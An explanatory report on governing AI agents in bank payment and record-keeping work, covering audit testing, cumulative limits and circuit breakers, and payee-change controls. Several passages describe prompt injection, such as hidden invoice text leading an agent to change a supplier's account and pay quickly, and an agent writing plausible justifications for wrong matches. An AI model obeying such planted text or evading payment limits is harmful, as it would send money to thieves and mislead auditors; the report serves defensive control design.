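A change late in the year is particularly difficult because the auditor's opinion on ICFR applies to a single date, usually the last day of the fiscal year. Under AS 2201, a replacement control must have been in effect long enough for the auditor to test it, and an auditor who tested earlier in the year must consider what has changed since. An agent that handles 400 payments a day produces plenty of items to test within a week, but one that helps with the monthly close and is updated on 1 December will have run only once by year-end. A bank would be wise to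 avoid such updates in its last quarter, or to have employees perform the control in full until the new version has run long enough to be tested.

An agent is easier than a clerk to test before it starts work. The bank can keep several hundred old invoices with known correct answers, including difficult ones, and run them through each new version. If 299 cases drawn at random from its past invoices produce no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for invoices like those, at 95% confidence. The result does not cover new frauds or document formats, so the bank still has to sample live payments after the change. In one of Emett's example cases, a vendor's update to its text-recognition software made a contract-reading tool less accurate. Quarterly monitoring detected the drop, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours.

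A bank can restore an old version only if the vendor allows it, and a bank that buys its agent as part of an accounting package may not know which model the agent runs on. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, uses the term "invisible AI" for AI built into everyday business systems (CAQ 2026). For outside services, banks usually rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the provider's controls over work that affects its customers' accounts. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) cautions that standard SOC 1 reports may not cover the risks specific to agents. A report that covers January to September gives no evidence about a model installed in October, so the bank should ask the vendor for notice of each change and run its own tests.

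KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025) reports that Anita Doutt of the SEC's accounting staff stressed audit trails at a December 2025 conference and called for continuous monitoring of AI models instead of periodic checks. Continuous monitoring is sensible, but it mostly detects changes in what the bank already measures. A dashboard will show a falling match rate, but an agent that has started approving more bad invoices may appear to have improved.

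### When the agent performs a key control

Companies do not yet have a settled way to decide which AI tools fall under section 404, according to Financial Executives International, an association of finance executives. Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a consultancy's guide, offers a workable test: an agent is within internal control over financial reporting if it performs or supports a control; produces information a control relies on; initiates, authorizes or records a transaction; changes relevant master data; or can affect a significant account. Any agent that prepares supplier payments meets this test, but what the auditor needs depends on who checks whose work.

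Testing is most demanding when the agent itself is the control. For example, an agent might compare each invoice with the purchase order and delivery record and, if they agree, post the invoice for payment without human review. The auditor then needs the prompt, settings and model version in use on each date, and a log of what the agent received and did. Crowe's *AI for ICFR* adds exception logs to the evidence for agents that people only monitor. The auditor should also repeat the match from the original documents for a sample of posted invoices, including ones that went through smoothly.

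EY observes that many organizations can control the final output but cannot consistently show how the decision was made. An agent's written reasons are not enough to fill that gap, because a model can write a plausible justification for a wrong match. Its explanation resembles a clerk's answer to an auditor's question. Under AS 2201, auditors cannot rely on such answers alone to conclude that a control is effective, and there is no good reason to treat an agent's explanation differently.

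Precision here means the size of error the match will let through. If the agent ignores differences of up to £500, across 100,000 payments a year it could miss up to £50 million. The true figure will be far lower because most invoices are correct, but the bank should be able to show how it chose the limit. If the bank relies on a later control, such as the budget owner's monthly review, to compensate for the agent's mistakes, AS 2201 requires that control to be precise enough to catch a material error by itself.

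The auditor has to test whether the data, which include the orders, the delivery records and the supplier record, are complete and accurate. An agent's data also include the policy documents it retrieves, so the outdated payment procedure in the *TRACE* example would be a data failure, much like an outdated interest-rate table. The agent can also contaminate its own evidence. If it cannot read the amount on an invoice and fills in the amount from the purchase order, the two will always match.

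In Emett's example, such an agent posts automatically only when its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the item breaks no policy, and it sends everything else to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and sampling follows to confirm that the agent is still accurate. Emett also suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change for probabilistic systems, with companies setting acceptable ranges for several measures instead of a single pass or fail. AS 2201 already partly allows for this, since a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation. However, an agent could always get one type of invoice wrong and still have an average error rate within the acceptable range, so the ranges should apply to each type of invoice separately.

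A bank can avoid much of this work by keeping the agent out of the key control. The agent reads the invoice, and a policy engine (fixed rules in ordinary software) compares the figures and holds any payment that does not match. The auditor can test the matching rule once and focus sampling on whether the agent copied the figures correctly. This seems the better design wherever a rule can express the check.

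### When a person reviews the agent's work

If an employee approves what the agent prepares, the employee's review is the control, and the auditor can sample it as before, but may still need to examine the agent. Emett's test is whether the bank relies on the agent, meaning that management depends on its output as part of the evidence that a control works. If the agent matches entries to documents, the bank is relying on it when the manager approves the entries based on its output alone, but not when the manager repeats the match for all or a sample of the entries and records having done so. A bank that relies on the agent also needs evidence about the agent itself, including its model version, its settings and how staff resolved exceptions.

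Crowe is more lenient about human review and lists the reviewer's sign-off as acceptable evidence, alongside re-performance or documented corroboration. Emett's position is safer for payments, because a sign-off proves only that someone with the manager's login clicked a button. Better evidence would include when the manager opened the invoice, which figures he compared, what questions he asked, and which payments he sent back and why. The log can also show that his review was inadequate. If he approved 400 payments in 40 minutes, he spent an average of six seconds on each, and his signature will not convince an auditor that he read them.

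Even careful records may not show whether the manager catches errors, because a sample of approvals contains few errors to catch. If the agent gets 2% of payments wrong, there is a 60% chance that 25 sampled payments contain no error. A manager who approved every payment without checking it would then get the same result as a careful one. The auditor can instead repeat the review on items that the agent is known to have got wrong, or the bank can plant errors in the queue and block them from being paid. If the bank plants 25 errors and the manager catches them all, his miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 11%.

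The review also has to be precise enough to detect the problem it is meant to catch. If a manager approves a daily batch of £2 million and investigates only when the total differs from the forecast by more than 5%, a £48,000 payment to a fake supplier would not by itself trigger an investigation, because it is within the £100,000 margin. The review may still help detect a system fault, but it cannot replace a check of each payment.

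Finally, the auditor has to test the information the manager saw. If the screen shows an invoice amount that the agent extracted, the auditor should compare it with the invoice. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB's amended standard on audit evidence requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of information that a company receives from outside and gives them in electronic form. They must test either the information or the company's controls over it. The PCAOB (2025) has published examples of how to apply this requirement. A supplier's emailed invoice is an obvious case, and a bank that keeps only the agent's extracted figures and discards the original file makes its auditor's job much harder.

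### When an agent reviews a person's work

An agent can also check what employees have prepared. KPMG's account of the December 2025 conference describes agents that audit every employee expense report, whereas people had previously audited only small samples. If employees review 5% of the reports and catch 95% of the errors in them, they find fewer than 5% of all errors. An agent that reads every report finds more than twelve times as many, even if it catches only 60% of errors.

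The audit work depends on whether the bank relies on the agent. If an employee still checks each payment and that check is sufficient, the agent is an extra safeguard. AS 2201 does not require the auditor to test redundant controls, so the bank benefits from the agent with little extra audit work. But if the bank cuts the human check because the agent finds so much, the agent becomes the key control and needs the same evidence as an agent that matches invoices on its own. Banks could easily come to rely on the agent without anyone deciding to, so management should record which check it relies on.

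The evidence is also incomplete, because there is a record of the items the agent flagged but not of the errors it missed. An auditor who looks only at the flags can establish that they were mostly justified and that somebody followed them up. To find out what the agent missed, the auditor has to sample the items it did not flag and check them by hand. Even then, if only 1% of entries are wrong, a sample of 60 unflagged entries would contain no errors more than half the time, even if the agent had flagged nothing all year. Planted errors are therefore more informative here too.

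The precision of the agent's review depends on what triggers a flag. A bank may raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the review will then catch fewer errors too. The auditor should check who approved each change to the threshold and what testing followed.

The agent should collect its evidence from the original source. If it checks a clerk's payment against an invoice the clerk uploaded, a dishonest clerk can upload a false invoice that matches the payment, and the agent will confirm the match. It should take the order from the purchasing system and the account number from the supplier record, neither of which the clerk can change. If another agent prepared the payment, the auditor also has to consider whether the two agents share a model, since KPMG warns that a single flaw in a shared model can affect every agent that uses it.

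## Cumulative limits, velocity caps and circuit breakers since 2010

An auditor's sample can show whether a bank's controls worked over the past year, but it comes too late to stop a faulty agent from sending out a great deal of money in one afternoon. Stockbrokers faced this problem first because their software was already placing orders faster than anyone could read them.

By 2010 a trading algorithm could place more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the market access rule, includes an estimate that a faulty algorithm repeating an order for 300 shares at $20 at that speed would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if staff took two minutes to notice. Some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identity with no checks on their orders, which the industry called naked access.

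SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to set credit and capital limits in advance and to use software that rejects any order that would exceed them. The software must also reject apparent mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders at absurd prices. These checks must run before an order reaches the exchange, and the broker must control them directly. The SEC would not let customers run them, because a customer would then be "policing itself".

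### Why Knight Capital's limits did not stop the orders

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

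On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders triggered the old function on the eighth server. The function should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares and had not retested the function. The server kept sending orders for about 45 minutes. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

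Knight did have limits, but none of them could stop the router.

| Control Knight had | Why the orders went out anyway |
|---|---|
| Checks in the systems that fed the router | The fault was in the router, after those checks |
| A cap on prices more than 9.5% from the best quote | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, as these 212 had |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares collected | Knight had not linked the limit to the software that sent orders |
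| Position limits for some trading groups | They left out orders that the firm had sent but exchanges had not yet executed |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they happened, displayed no limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when volume was high |

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions build up but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account mixed shares from several sources. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which triggered the old function there too. Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

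The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule. One of the missing controls it named was a comparison of the orders entering the router with the orders leaving it, which would have shown 212 going in and millions coming out. A bank can likewise compare the invoices its agent receives with the payments the agent sends, although this check would not detect forged invoices.

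### Exposure before anyone notices

Suppose a bank requires a manager's approval for payments above £10,000. An agent misreads a batch of invoices, or follows an instruction hidden in one, and starts sending payments of £9,900 at a rate of 50 an hour. No manager sees them, because each is below the threshold. If staff notice after three hours, the agent will have sent 150 payments worth £1,485,000.

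The exposure is the size of each payment, times the number of payments per hour, times the hours before somebody notices. The approval threshold restricts only the size of each payment. Closer monitoring shortens the delay, but even if staff notice within half an hour, the bank has already sent £247,500. A cumulative limit caps the total however fast the agent works. With a limit of £100,000 a day, the agent sends ten payments totalling £99,000 in 12 minutes, and the software refuses the eleventh.

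The table adds one limit at a time to the approval threshold and shows what leaves the bank in the three hours.

| Added limit | Payments sent | Money gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | £1,485,000 |
| Velocity cap of 20 payments an hour | 60 | £594,000 |
| Cumulative limit of £100,000 a day | 10 | £99,000 |
| £20,000 a day per payee, all payments to one payee | 2 | £19,800 |
| £20,000 a day per payee, every payment to a different payee | 150 | £1,485,000 |

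A per-payee limit works best against a criminal who collects through one account, but it does nothing about an error that affects many suppliers. The velocity cap, which looks weak here, matters more when the amounts are small. An agent that sends mistaken refunds of £90 could make 1,111 before reaching £100,000, and staff would have to trace every one.

These limits can be combined with lists of approved payees. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agent payment systems, does this at several levels of strictness. One level allows up to $2,500 per payment to any of three recipients, and the next allows up to $500 to a single recipient, with a daily cap as well. A policy engine can be stricter still if it considers the agent's earlier steps. *Sapien* (2026), a design for such an engine, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The engine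 makes the agent read the transaction history first, then allows a refund only to a sender and for an amount found in that history.

If a daily limit resets at midnight, the agent can send ten payments just before midnight and ten just after, a total of £198,000 in 24 minutes. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. The agent can still send £99,000 every day if nobody is watching, so a refused payment should also alert someone.

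### What counts towards the limit

The SEC requires brokers to count orders when they enter them, because waiting for an order to execute leaves time to send many more. A broker may discount orders that are unlikely to execute if it has a reasonable model and keeps checking the model's accuracy. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for online services, counts only payments that have settled or that the agent has already used. That keeps abandoned requests out of the total, but an agent could send several payments before the first one settles. Banks have little reason to discount pending payments, since most of the payments they send go through.

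A bank should also count gross amounts toward a cumulative limit. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, lets an agent pass part of its budget to another agent. In an early version, an agent could increase its own budget by passing on a negative amount. The next version fixed this. A credit note entered as a negative payment could similarly free up room under a bank's limit if the software adds it to the total.

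If payments that an employee approves counted towards the agent's £100,000 daily limit, one legitimate bill, the £48,000 invoice for the cash machines, would use up nearly half of it. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed protocol, lets an agent spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month without approval. In *Provable Authority* (2026), a related design, two people approve a $50,000 payment to a new supplier. Their approval covers only that payment, and the agent's next proposal is subject to the same limits as before. This seems the right approach for a bank, which can set a separate, larger limit for approved payments.

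### When several agents share a limit

If five agents each have a £100,000 limit and the same fault affects all of them, the bank can lose up to £500,000. A shared limit avoids this, but the software has to handle simultaneous payments.

Suppose the agents have already sent nine payments of £9,900, or £89,100 in all. Two agents each propose another at the same time. The software checks both payments against the £89,100 total, finds each within the limit and releases them, bringing the total to £108,900. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this stale authorization, because the software acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. If all five agents had proposed a payment at once, the total would have reached £138,600.

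The software could process one payment at a time, but then unrelated payments would have to wait for each other. A better method is to check the total and reserve the amount in a single step, so that the second payment is checked against a total that already includes the first. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agent payments, counts reserved amounts in its rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. Peng and Wu tested two existing governance tools in a scripted purchasing exercise with no language model. As Peng and Wu configured them, both tools allowed actions based on out-of-date budgets, but the pair's own prototype did not.

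The bank can also divide the limit among the agents. The SEC allows a broker to split a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but the broker may not raise the limit at one exchange because the limit at another is unused. Fixed portions are easy to enforce, but they can leave part of the total unused, since one agent may reach its limit while the others are idle.

Human approval takes minutes or hours, so the total counted against a limit can change while a payment waits for a manager. The software must either reserve the amount during the wait or check the limit again after approval. Reserving is fairer to the manager, whose decision then stands, but reservations should expire because a faulty agent could fill the queue with proposals and use up the allowance other agents need.

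### Why the limits belong in a policy engine

*Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes soft limits, which depend on the agent following them, from hard limits, where separate software tracks what the agent has used and stops it. An instruction to the agent such as "never send more than £100,000 a day" is a soft limit. To follow it, the agent would have to keep an accurate running total across many conversations, including payments by other agents that it cannot see. Hidden text in an invoice might also cause it to act as if the limit had changed. A policy engine can take the total from the bank's payment records without reading the invoice.

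Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested enforced limits on six models, with ten trials each. In one test, a user claimed to have a manager's verbal approval and pressed the agent to delete some user accounts. When the agent had the deletion tools and was restrained only by hints in their descriptions, it deleted nothing and refused or escalated the request in 58% of trials. When the platform withheld those tools, it did so in 100% of trials. The platform also enforced a $500 cap on refunds, and no refund above the cap went through. Stettler and colleagues work for the company that sells the system, and they tested a simulated version of it. Such a cap limits the size of a mistake but does not improve the agent's judgment, so an unwanted $400 refund could still go out.

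In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, compared a written policy with fixed rules outside the model on 300 synthetic banking cases. Correct decisions rose from 42% to 91% with the rules. That probably overstates the benefit, since a rule-based score also determined which answers were correct. When the researchers removed information from the cases, accuracy was 39% with the rules and 33% without them. They tested only one family of models.

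Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, put a checking layer between AI sellers and difficult simulated buyers. Negotiations in which the seller took an unsafe action fell from 88% to none, and deals that followed all the rules rose from 12% to 96%. These results depended on repairing bad offers as well as blocking them, for instance by raising an $85 offer to the seller's $90 minimum. A bank should not repair payments this way, because cutting a £12,000 payment to £10,000 to fit the limit leaves the supplier short and may hide the reason the full payment was refused. The engine should instead refuse the payment and tell the agent to send it to a manager.

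All three experiments tested decisions one at a time, so they support enforcement outside the model more than they support any particular daily limit.

The engine's check should be the last step before a payment leaves the bank. Knight's checks came before the router, so they could not catch a fault inside it. The agent should also have no other way to send money, such as a password to the online banking site.

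In *AESP*, a payment goes through if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so a loose emergency policy can override a strict everyday one. If a bank's policy engine works this way, the bank should enforce its overall limit separately.

### Circuit breakers and who may restart

A cumulative limit blocks a payment but leaves the agent running, and the agent may then try a smaller amount or a different payee. A circuit breaker cuts off the agent's access to payments until a person restores it. Possible triggers include repeated blocked payments, a burst of new payees, or a run of payments just below the approval threshold. If the agent normally sends one or two payments a day of between £9,000 and £10,000, the bank could stop it at the fifth such payment within an hour.

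The bank's loss depends on whether the breaker acts before or after the fifth payment. A bank that counts payments after release would lose £49,500 in this example, while one that checks before release would lose £39,600. In *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which covers the cost of running agents, the breaker ends a session once spending passes a threshold but does not recover the call that crossed it. A bank whose breaker relies on delayed reports, as Knight's position screen sometimes did, could lose much more.

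Any employee who sees a problem should be able to stop the agent without a second person's approval. Restarting it or raising its limit should require maker-checker, with a checker from outside the payments team, because that team has a backlog to clear. *AESP* similarly requires a person to authorize any change that broadens an agent's permissions. Under the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker may change a limit that has blocked orders if the change is appropriate, follows the firm's procedures and has documented reasons.

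Knight's experience suggests that staff should disconnect the agent before looking for the cause. They should then review every payment since the fault began before restarting it. They should also carry over the day's total when they restart it, because three restarts with a fresh £100,000 each would raise the day's ceiling to £400,000. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a control on companies' spending on AI models that handles this well. When an administrator adds a new limit, the software immediately counts what users have already spent in that period towards it.

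### Setting the threshold

The SEC staff expect a broker to use reasonable business judgment in choosing a limit, and offer no formula for doing so. They also expect the broker to be able to show why it chose the figure, how the figure meaningfully limits exposure, and how it checks that the figure remains suitable.

A bank can set an agent's cumulative limit by comparing the most it is willing to lose before someone steps in with the agent's total on a busy but ordinary day. If the bank will accept a loss of £100,000 and the busy day comes to £80,000, a £100,000 limit works. If the busy day comes to £900,000, any single limit will either interrupt normal work or allow a larger loss than the bank will accept. The bank should then split the work into groups of payees or types of payment, each with its own limit.

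A bank that sets a limit that normal activity exceeds on 1% of days should expect two or three false stops in a year of 250 working days. If ten agents each have their own limit set this way, and their busy days are unrelated, at least one will stop on about 10% of days. In practice busy days often coincide, for example at month-end, so the bank may have fewer days with stops but several agents stopped at once. In *APEX*'s experiments, spending limits cut total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded. *APEX* describes the refusals as intentional, but a spending limit refuses every request that comes after the money runs out, including valid ones.

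Payroll is the clearest example of a false stop at a bank. If an agent has to pay 800 employees an average of £2,500 each, or £2 million in total, a cumulative limit of £100,000 would stop it after about 40 of them and leave the rest without their salaries. A false stop could also make the bank miss a settlement deadline for paying other institutions.

The bank knows these dates in advance and usually has a good idea of the totals. Payroll can have its own limit, equal to the total a manager has approved for the month and valid only on payday and for accounts in the employee records. The ordinary supplier limit stays at £100,000, which is safer than raising it for the day, when a criminal might expect less scrutiny. Stops should be equally narrow, so that a fault in supplier payments does not stop salaries. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes a similar separation, in which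 a user who exhausts the budget for one family of models can keep working with others.

The SEC also suggests early warnings as a limit approaches. On a busy day, these give a manager time to look at the payments and decide whether to raise the limit. They do little against a fast agent. In the £9,900 example, a warning at £80,000 would come with the ninth payment, a little over a minute before the tenth and last.

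### Payments caught half-way

When a circuit breaker trips, the bank can hold payments that are awaiting approval or approved but not yet sent. Whether it can recover payments already sent depends on the payment system and the receiving bank. SEC staff rejected a comparable fallback for trading, in which a broker lets an excessive order through and immediately tries to cancel it, because the exchange might execute the order first.

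A held payment should not go out automatically after the restart, even if a manager approved it. The supplier's account number may be part of the problem, and other payments may have used up the limit in the meantime. The software should repeat its checks and return the payment to the manager if anything has changed.

Banks also need a rule for batches that would exceed the limit. If the limit has room for only 10 of 30 supplier payments, the bank can send the 10 due first and hold the other 20. For payroll, it may be better to hold the whole file until a manager can look at it, provided this happens early enough for everyone to be paid on time.

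*Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) demonstrates another approach, in which an agent proposes splitting a digital-token payment that exceeds a threshold. The first part goes through, and the rest stays locked until the buyer provides evidence of where the money came from. In a bank, letting an agent split payments would be risky, because people also split payments to avoid approval thresholds. The policy engine would have to treat both parts as one payment and count the full amount from the start.

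The most likely mistake after a stop is paying someone twice. An agent may have sent a payment but not yet recorded it when the breaker cut its access, so after the restart it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. Part of Knight's system had recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but the router never received that information. Each payment should carry a unique reference based on the invoice, and the policy engine should refuse any reference it has already released. Staff should also compare the agent's records with the bank's payment records before restarting it.

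## Control of payee and customer record changes since 2016

Spending limits don't catch a change to a supplier's account number, because the change itself moves no money. For example, a thief might persuade a bank to replace the account number it holds for the firm that maintains its cash machines. The firm's next invoice, for £48,000, is genuine, and the payment matches the invoice, the order and the supplier record, so the clerk and the manager can both do their jobs and still send the money to the thief.

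A third approver would not help if they checked the payment against the same record, and neither would reconciliation, since the ledger and the bank statement both show £48,000 going to that supplier. The bank may learn of the theft only when the real supplier asks for its money, and by then a second month's payment may have gone to the same account. The bank therefore has to control changes to the record.

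### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Banks tightened their controls after a February 2016 theft from the account that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, keeps at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The most detailed official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, a 2018 press release about charges that no court had yet tested. According to the release, the thieves entered the bank's network through phishing emails and reached the computers connected to Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They then sent "fraudulently authenticated" messages telling the New York Fed to move money to accounts elsewhere in Asia.

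The Daily Star, citing a Bangladeshi investigation, reports that the thieves used one official's user name and password to create 35 payment messages overnight, totaling about $951 million. ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* reports that checks flagged 30 of them but staff let the other five through. Those five moved $101 million, of which Bangladesh recovered the $20 million sent to Sri Lanka. Fortune (2016) reported that the other $81 million went to the Philippines and then into casinos.

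Unlike the fraud against the cash-machine firm, this one used forged payment messages, not an altered supplier record. The weakness was the same, because valid credentials showed which bank had sent the messages but not whether the payees were genuine. The dollar accounts in the Philippines had sat unused since May 2015, and a control on new payees should stop a payment of millions to an account with no history.

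Bangladesh Bank also kept a second record of its transfers, printing a paper copy of each one overnight. On the Friday morning, the four employees on duty found the printer tray empty, assumed an ordinary fault and went home without telling a superior, according to Digitalic's *La rapina digitale da 951 milioni di dollari e il vassoio vuoto*. The thieves had disabled the printer. A second record is a weak check if an intruder can reach it through the same system, and a missing report should raise an alarm.

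The weekend also helped the thieves, because Bangladesh Bank closes on Fridays and Saturdays and the New York Fed on Saturdays and Sundays. Bangladeshi officials sent four emails and a fax asking New York to stop the payments. The officials said the two banks then agreed on a multi-tiered system for authenticating payments, Financial Advisor reported. In September 2026 Bangladesh was still missing $66 million and no trial had begun. That November the Bangladeshi police missed the filing date for their investigation report for the hundredth time, according to the news site bdnews24.com (2026).

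Swift responded with a customer security programme. Its controls framework dates from 2017, according to the security company usd, and includes both mandatory controls for every Swift user and advisory ones, according to Swift's *Understand Controls*. Deloitte reports that the 2026 version has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls, and that every user must attest each year that it complies, supported by an independent assessment. One group of controls requires users to "Manage Identities and Separate Privileges", and another covers the detection of unusual transaction records.

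Since 2026, banks have also had to protect the connectors that carry payments from their back-office systems to Swift. BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026* explains that attackers may be able to alter payment data there before security controls detect the change. A false account number in the supplier record enters the payment process before this point, so a bank can meet all 26 controls and still send an authenticated payment to a thief.

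### Losses from false payment instructions

In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates the email account of a supplier, lawyer or executive and sends false payment instructions. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records losses of $3,046,598,558 from 24,768 complaints in 2025, or about $123,000 per complaint. Losses were 10% higher than in 2024 ($2,770,151,146) but only 3% higher than in 2023.

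These figures cover many kinds of email payment fraud, so they overstate the losses from changed supplier accounts, but they also leave out victims who never complained to the FBI. In a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 74% of US organizations reported business email compromise in 2025. The survey counts organizations rather than money, so it shows how often criminals try but very little about how often they succeed.

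### Controlling the change

Suppose an email in a supplier's name gives new bank details. An accounts clerk enters the new account number as a pending change, and a second employee checks it against the request and the existing record before approving it. Until then, payments go to the old account, so the supplier still gets the money if the request is false. If the request is genuine and the supplier has already closed the old account, the payment should come back and the bank can send it again. Dual control prevents one employee from changing the record alone, but it does little against a good forgery because both employees are reading the same email.

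Someone other than the clerk should therefore call the supplier on a number the bank held before the request arrived, because a number given in the email may belong to a fraudster. An incoming call doesn't verify the request either. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* reports that in early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with apparent colleagues, all of them AI-generated, and approved 15 transfers worth about $25 million. Eftsure sells payment verification, but its advice to confirm new payees and changed bank details through a separate channel is sound. The caller should ask the supplier to state the account number, because someone asked only whether the supplier has changed banks may say yes without checking.

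A thief can defeat the call-back by first asking the bank to update the supplier's phone number, which the bank does not treat as a payment change. When the thief asks to change the supplier's account a month later, the bank calls the thief to confirm it. A bank should treat a change of phone number or email address as a payee change, and call a number that has been on file for a minimum period, such as 90 days.

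The next control is a cooling-off period, during which the new account cannot receive a first payment. The bank notifies the supplier at both its old and new addresses so that somebody can object to the change. A hold of five working days rarely delays an invoice with 30 days to pay. The hold has to include time when the people who could object are at work. A 24-hour hold on the Bangladesh Bank messages would have run out during the Bangladeshi weekend. Thieves often invent an emergency, so a bank that waives the hold whenever a supplier is in a hurry would let them avoid it.

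Finally, the bank bars any one party from both changing a payee and paying it. This stops an employee from inventing a supplier, adding it to the records and paying its invoices. It does not stop the theft of the £48,000, because the thief needs only to get the record changed and honest employees then make the payment. The call-back and the cooling-off period are the main defences against that fraud, although checking that the payee's name matches the account before payment can also catch some cases.

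### Agents that read emails and invoices

An agent can do much of the clerk's work. It can read the supplier's email, find the right record, extract the new number and prepare the change. The danger comes from giving one agent both access to the mailbox and permission to edit the records.

Hidden wording in an invoice does more harm when the agent that reads it can also edit supplier records. In a hypothetical example from Eftsure, an agent treats text in an invoice's notes field as a request to update the supplier's account and pay quickly. The access check passes because the agent has permission to edit suppliers. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted system that someone with less authority manipulates into acting for them. Eftsure also cites a real case from July 2026, in which a hidden comment in a code review could make Microsoft's Azure DevOps agent follow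 an attacker's instructions with the reviewer's access. That case involved software development and does not show how often such an attack would work on a bank.

The attack works only if the agent reads outside text, has permission to change the record, and can make the change without an independent check. A bank that wants the agent to read invoices can still remove the other two conditions. The agent drafts the change, and a policy engine blocks it until one employee has made the call-back and a second has approved the change on a screen showing the old and new values. In Stettler and colleagues' simulated tests, withholding a tool worked better than describing the tool's limits to the agent, which supports this arrangement.

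Another defence is to limit what reaches the model. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. Separate software extracts the fields that the check requires, removes free text and replaces personal details with tokens before passing the result to the model. An instruction in the margin of a document therefore does not reach the model. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that a crafted value inside one of the extracted fields still could.

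The remaining gap is wider for payee changes, because a forged invoice can carry the thief's account number without any hidden instruction. Better filtering cannot fix this, since the false number is ordinary data that the extraction software copies correctly. Verifying the number requires a source outside the document, such as the supplier, reached on a known phone number.

An agent should not make the confirmation call itself unless the bank can verify the call independently. If the evidence is the agent's note that "the supplier confirmed", any manipulation behind the change could also have produced the note. The phone system's log would at least record which number the agent dialled and how long the call lasted, but it would be safer for an employee to call large suppliers. Checking fifteen changes a day at ten minutes each would take two and a half hours, so the agent saves typing but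 not most of the checking.

The rule that no party may both change a payee's record and pay that payee also needs a wider definition of "party". Two agents with separate logins, one updating supplier records and the other preparing payments, could both receive the same planted instruction if they read the same mailbox. The bank should count such agents as a single party, along with any employee who can edit their instructions.

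Cumulative limits also need adjusting to cover record changes. If an agent enters the wrong payment details for five suppliers that are each owed £48,000, and people approve the payments, £240,000 will go astray while the agent's own spending total stays at zero. The bank can cap the number of records an agent may change in a day and, separately, the total value of payments to recently changed payees, whoever approves them.

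### Customer records and onboarding

Errors in customer records can do as much damage as errors in payment instructions. Many banks text customers a one-time security code when they log in or make a transfer. If an agent replaces the customer's phone number with a thief's, the thief receives the codes. If it mistypes a digit, a stranger receives them and the customer is locked out.

The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, though not all involved a changed phone number. Thieves who take over an account may send 50 or more payments at once to accounts at several banks, which leaves little time to react after the first one. A change of phone number should therefore trigger a message to the old number and a few days of lower transfer limits. The bank also needs another way to verify customers who have lost their phones, so that the control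 doesn't lock them out.

Banks send replacement cards and statements to the address on a customer's record, so a thief may change that address before ordering a new card. A mistake in the address can also send the customer's financial details to a stranger.

A company's beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control it, and banks screen their names against sanctions lists and other warnings. If an agent overlooks a 30% shareholder in a company's ownership chart, the screening software checks everyone else and finds no match, and every later screening repeats the omission until somebody corrects the record. Agents make bulk errors more likely, because one misreading of a common form can affect every company that files it. A second employee should compare the recorded owners with the original document, or with an official company register where one exists, and not with the agent's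 list.

Guda and colleagues provide rare figures from live onboarding work. Before the agents were introduced, staff and fixed rules handled about 100 cases a day, with a median wait of two to three days. The agents then resolved about four in five cases on the same day, and people completed the rest within a week. These figures, which come from the people who built the system, measure speed but not how many false identities the agents accepted or how well they resisted planted text.

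The reported failures were mundane. An outdated policy stayed in the document store, so the agents kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. Access reviews found that agents' accounts had far broader permissions than any single task required, because the bank's access system was designed for human employees with defined jobs. Internal audit found the outdated policy, which a bank that tested its agents only with simulated attacks would probably have missed.

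### What a bank can restore

A bank that keeps the old value can reverse almost any record change, but it cannot always undo what happened while the wrong value was in use.

| Wrong change | What the bank can restore | What may be permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's account number | The old number | Payments already sent |
| Customer's phone number | The old number | Codes a stranger has used, and the transfers they approved |
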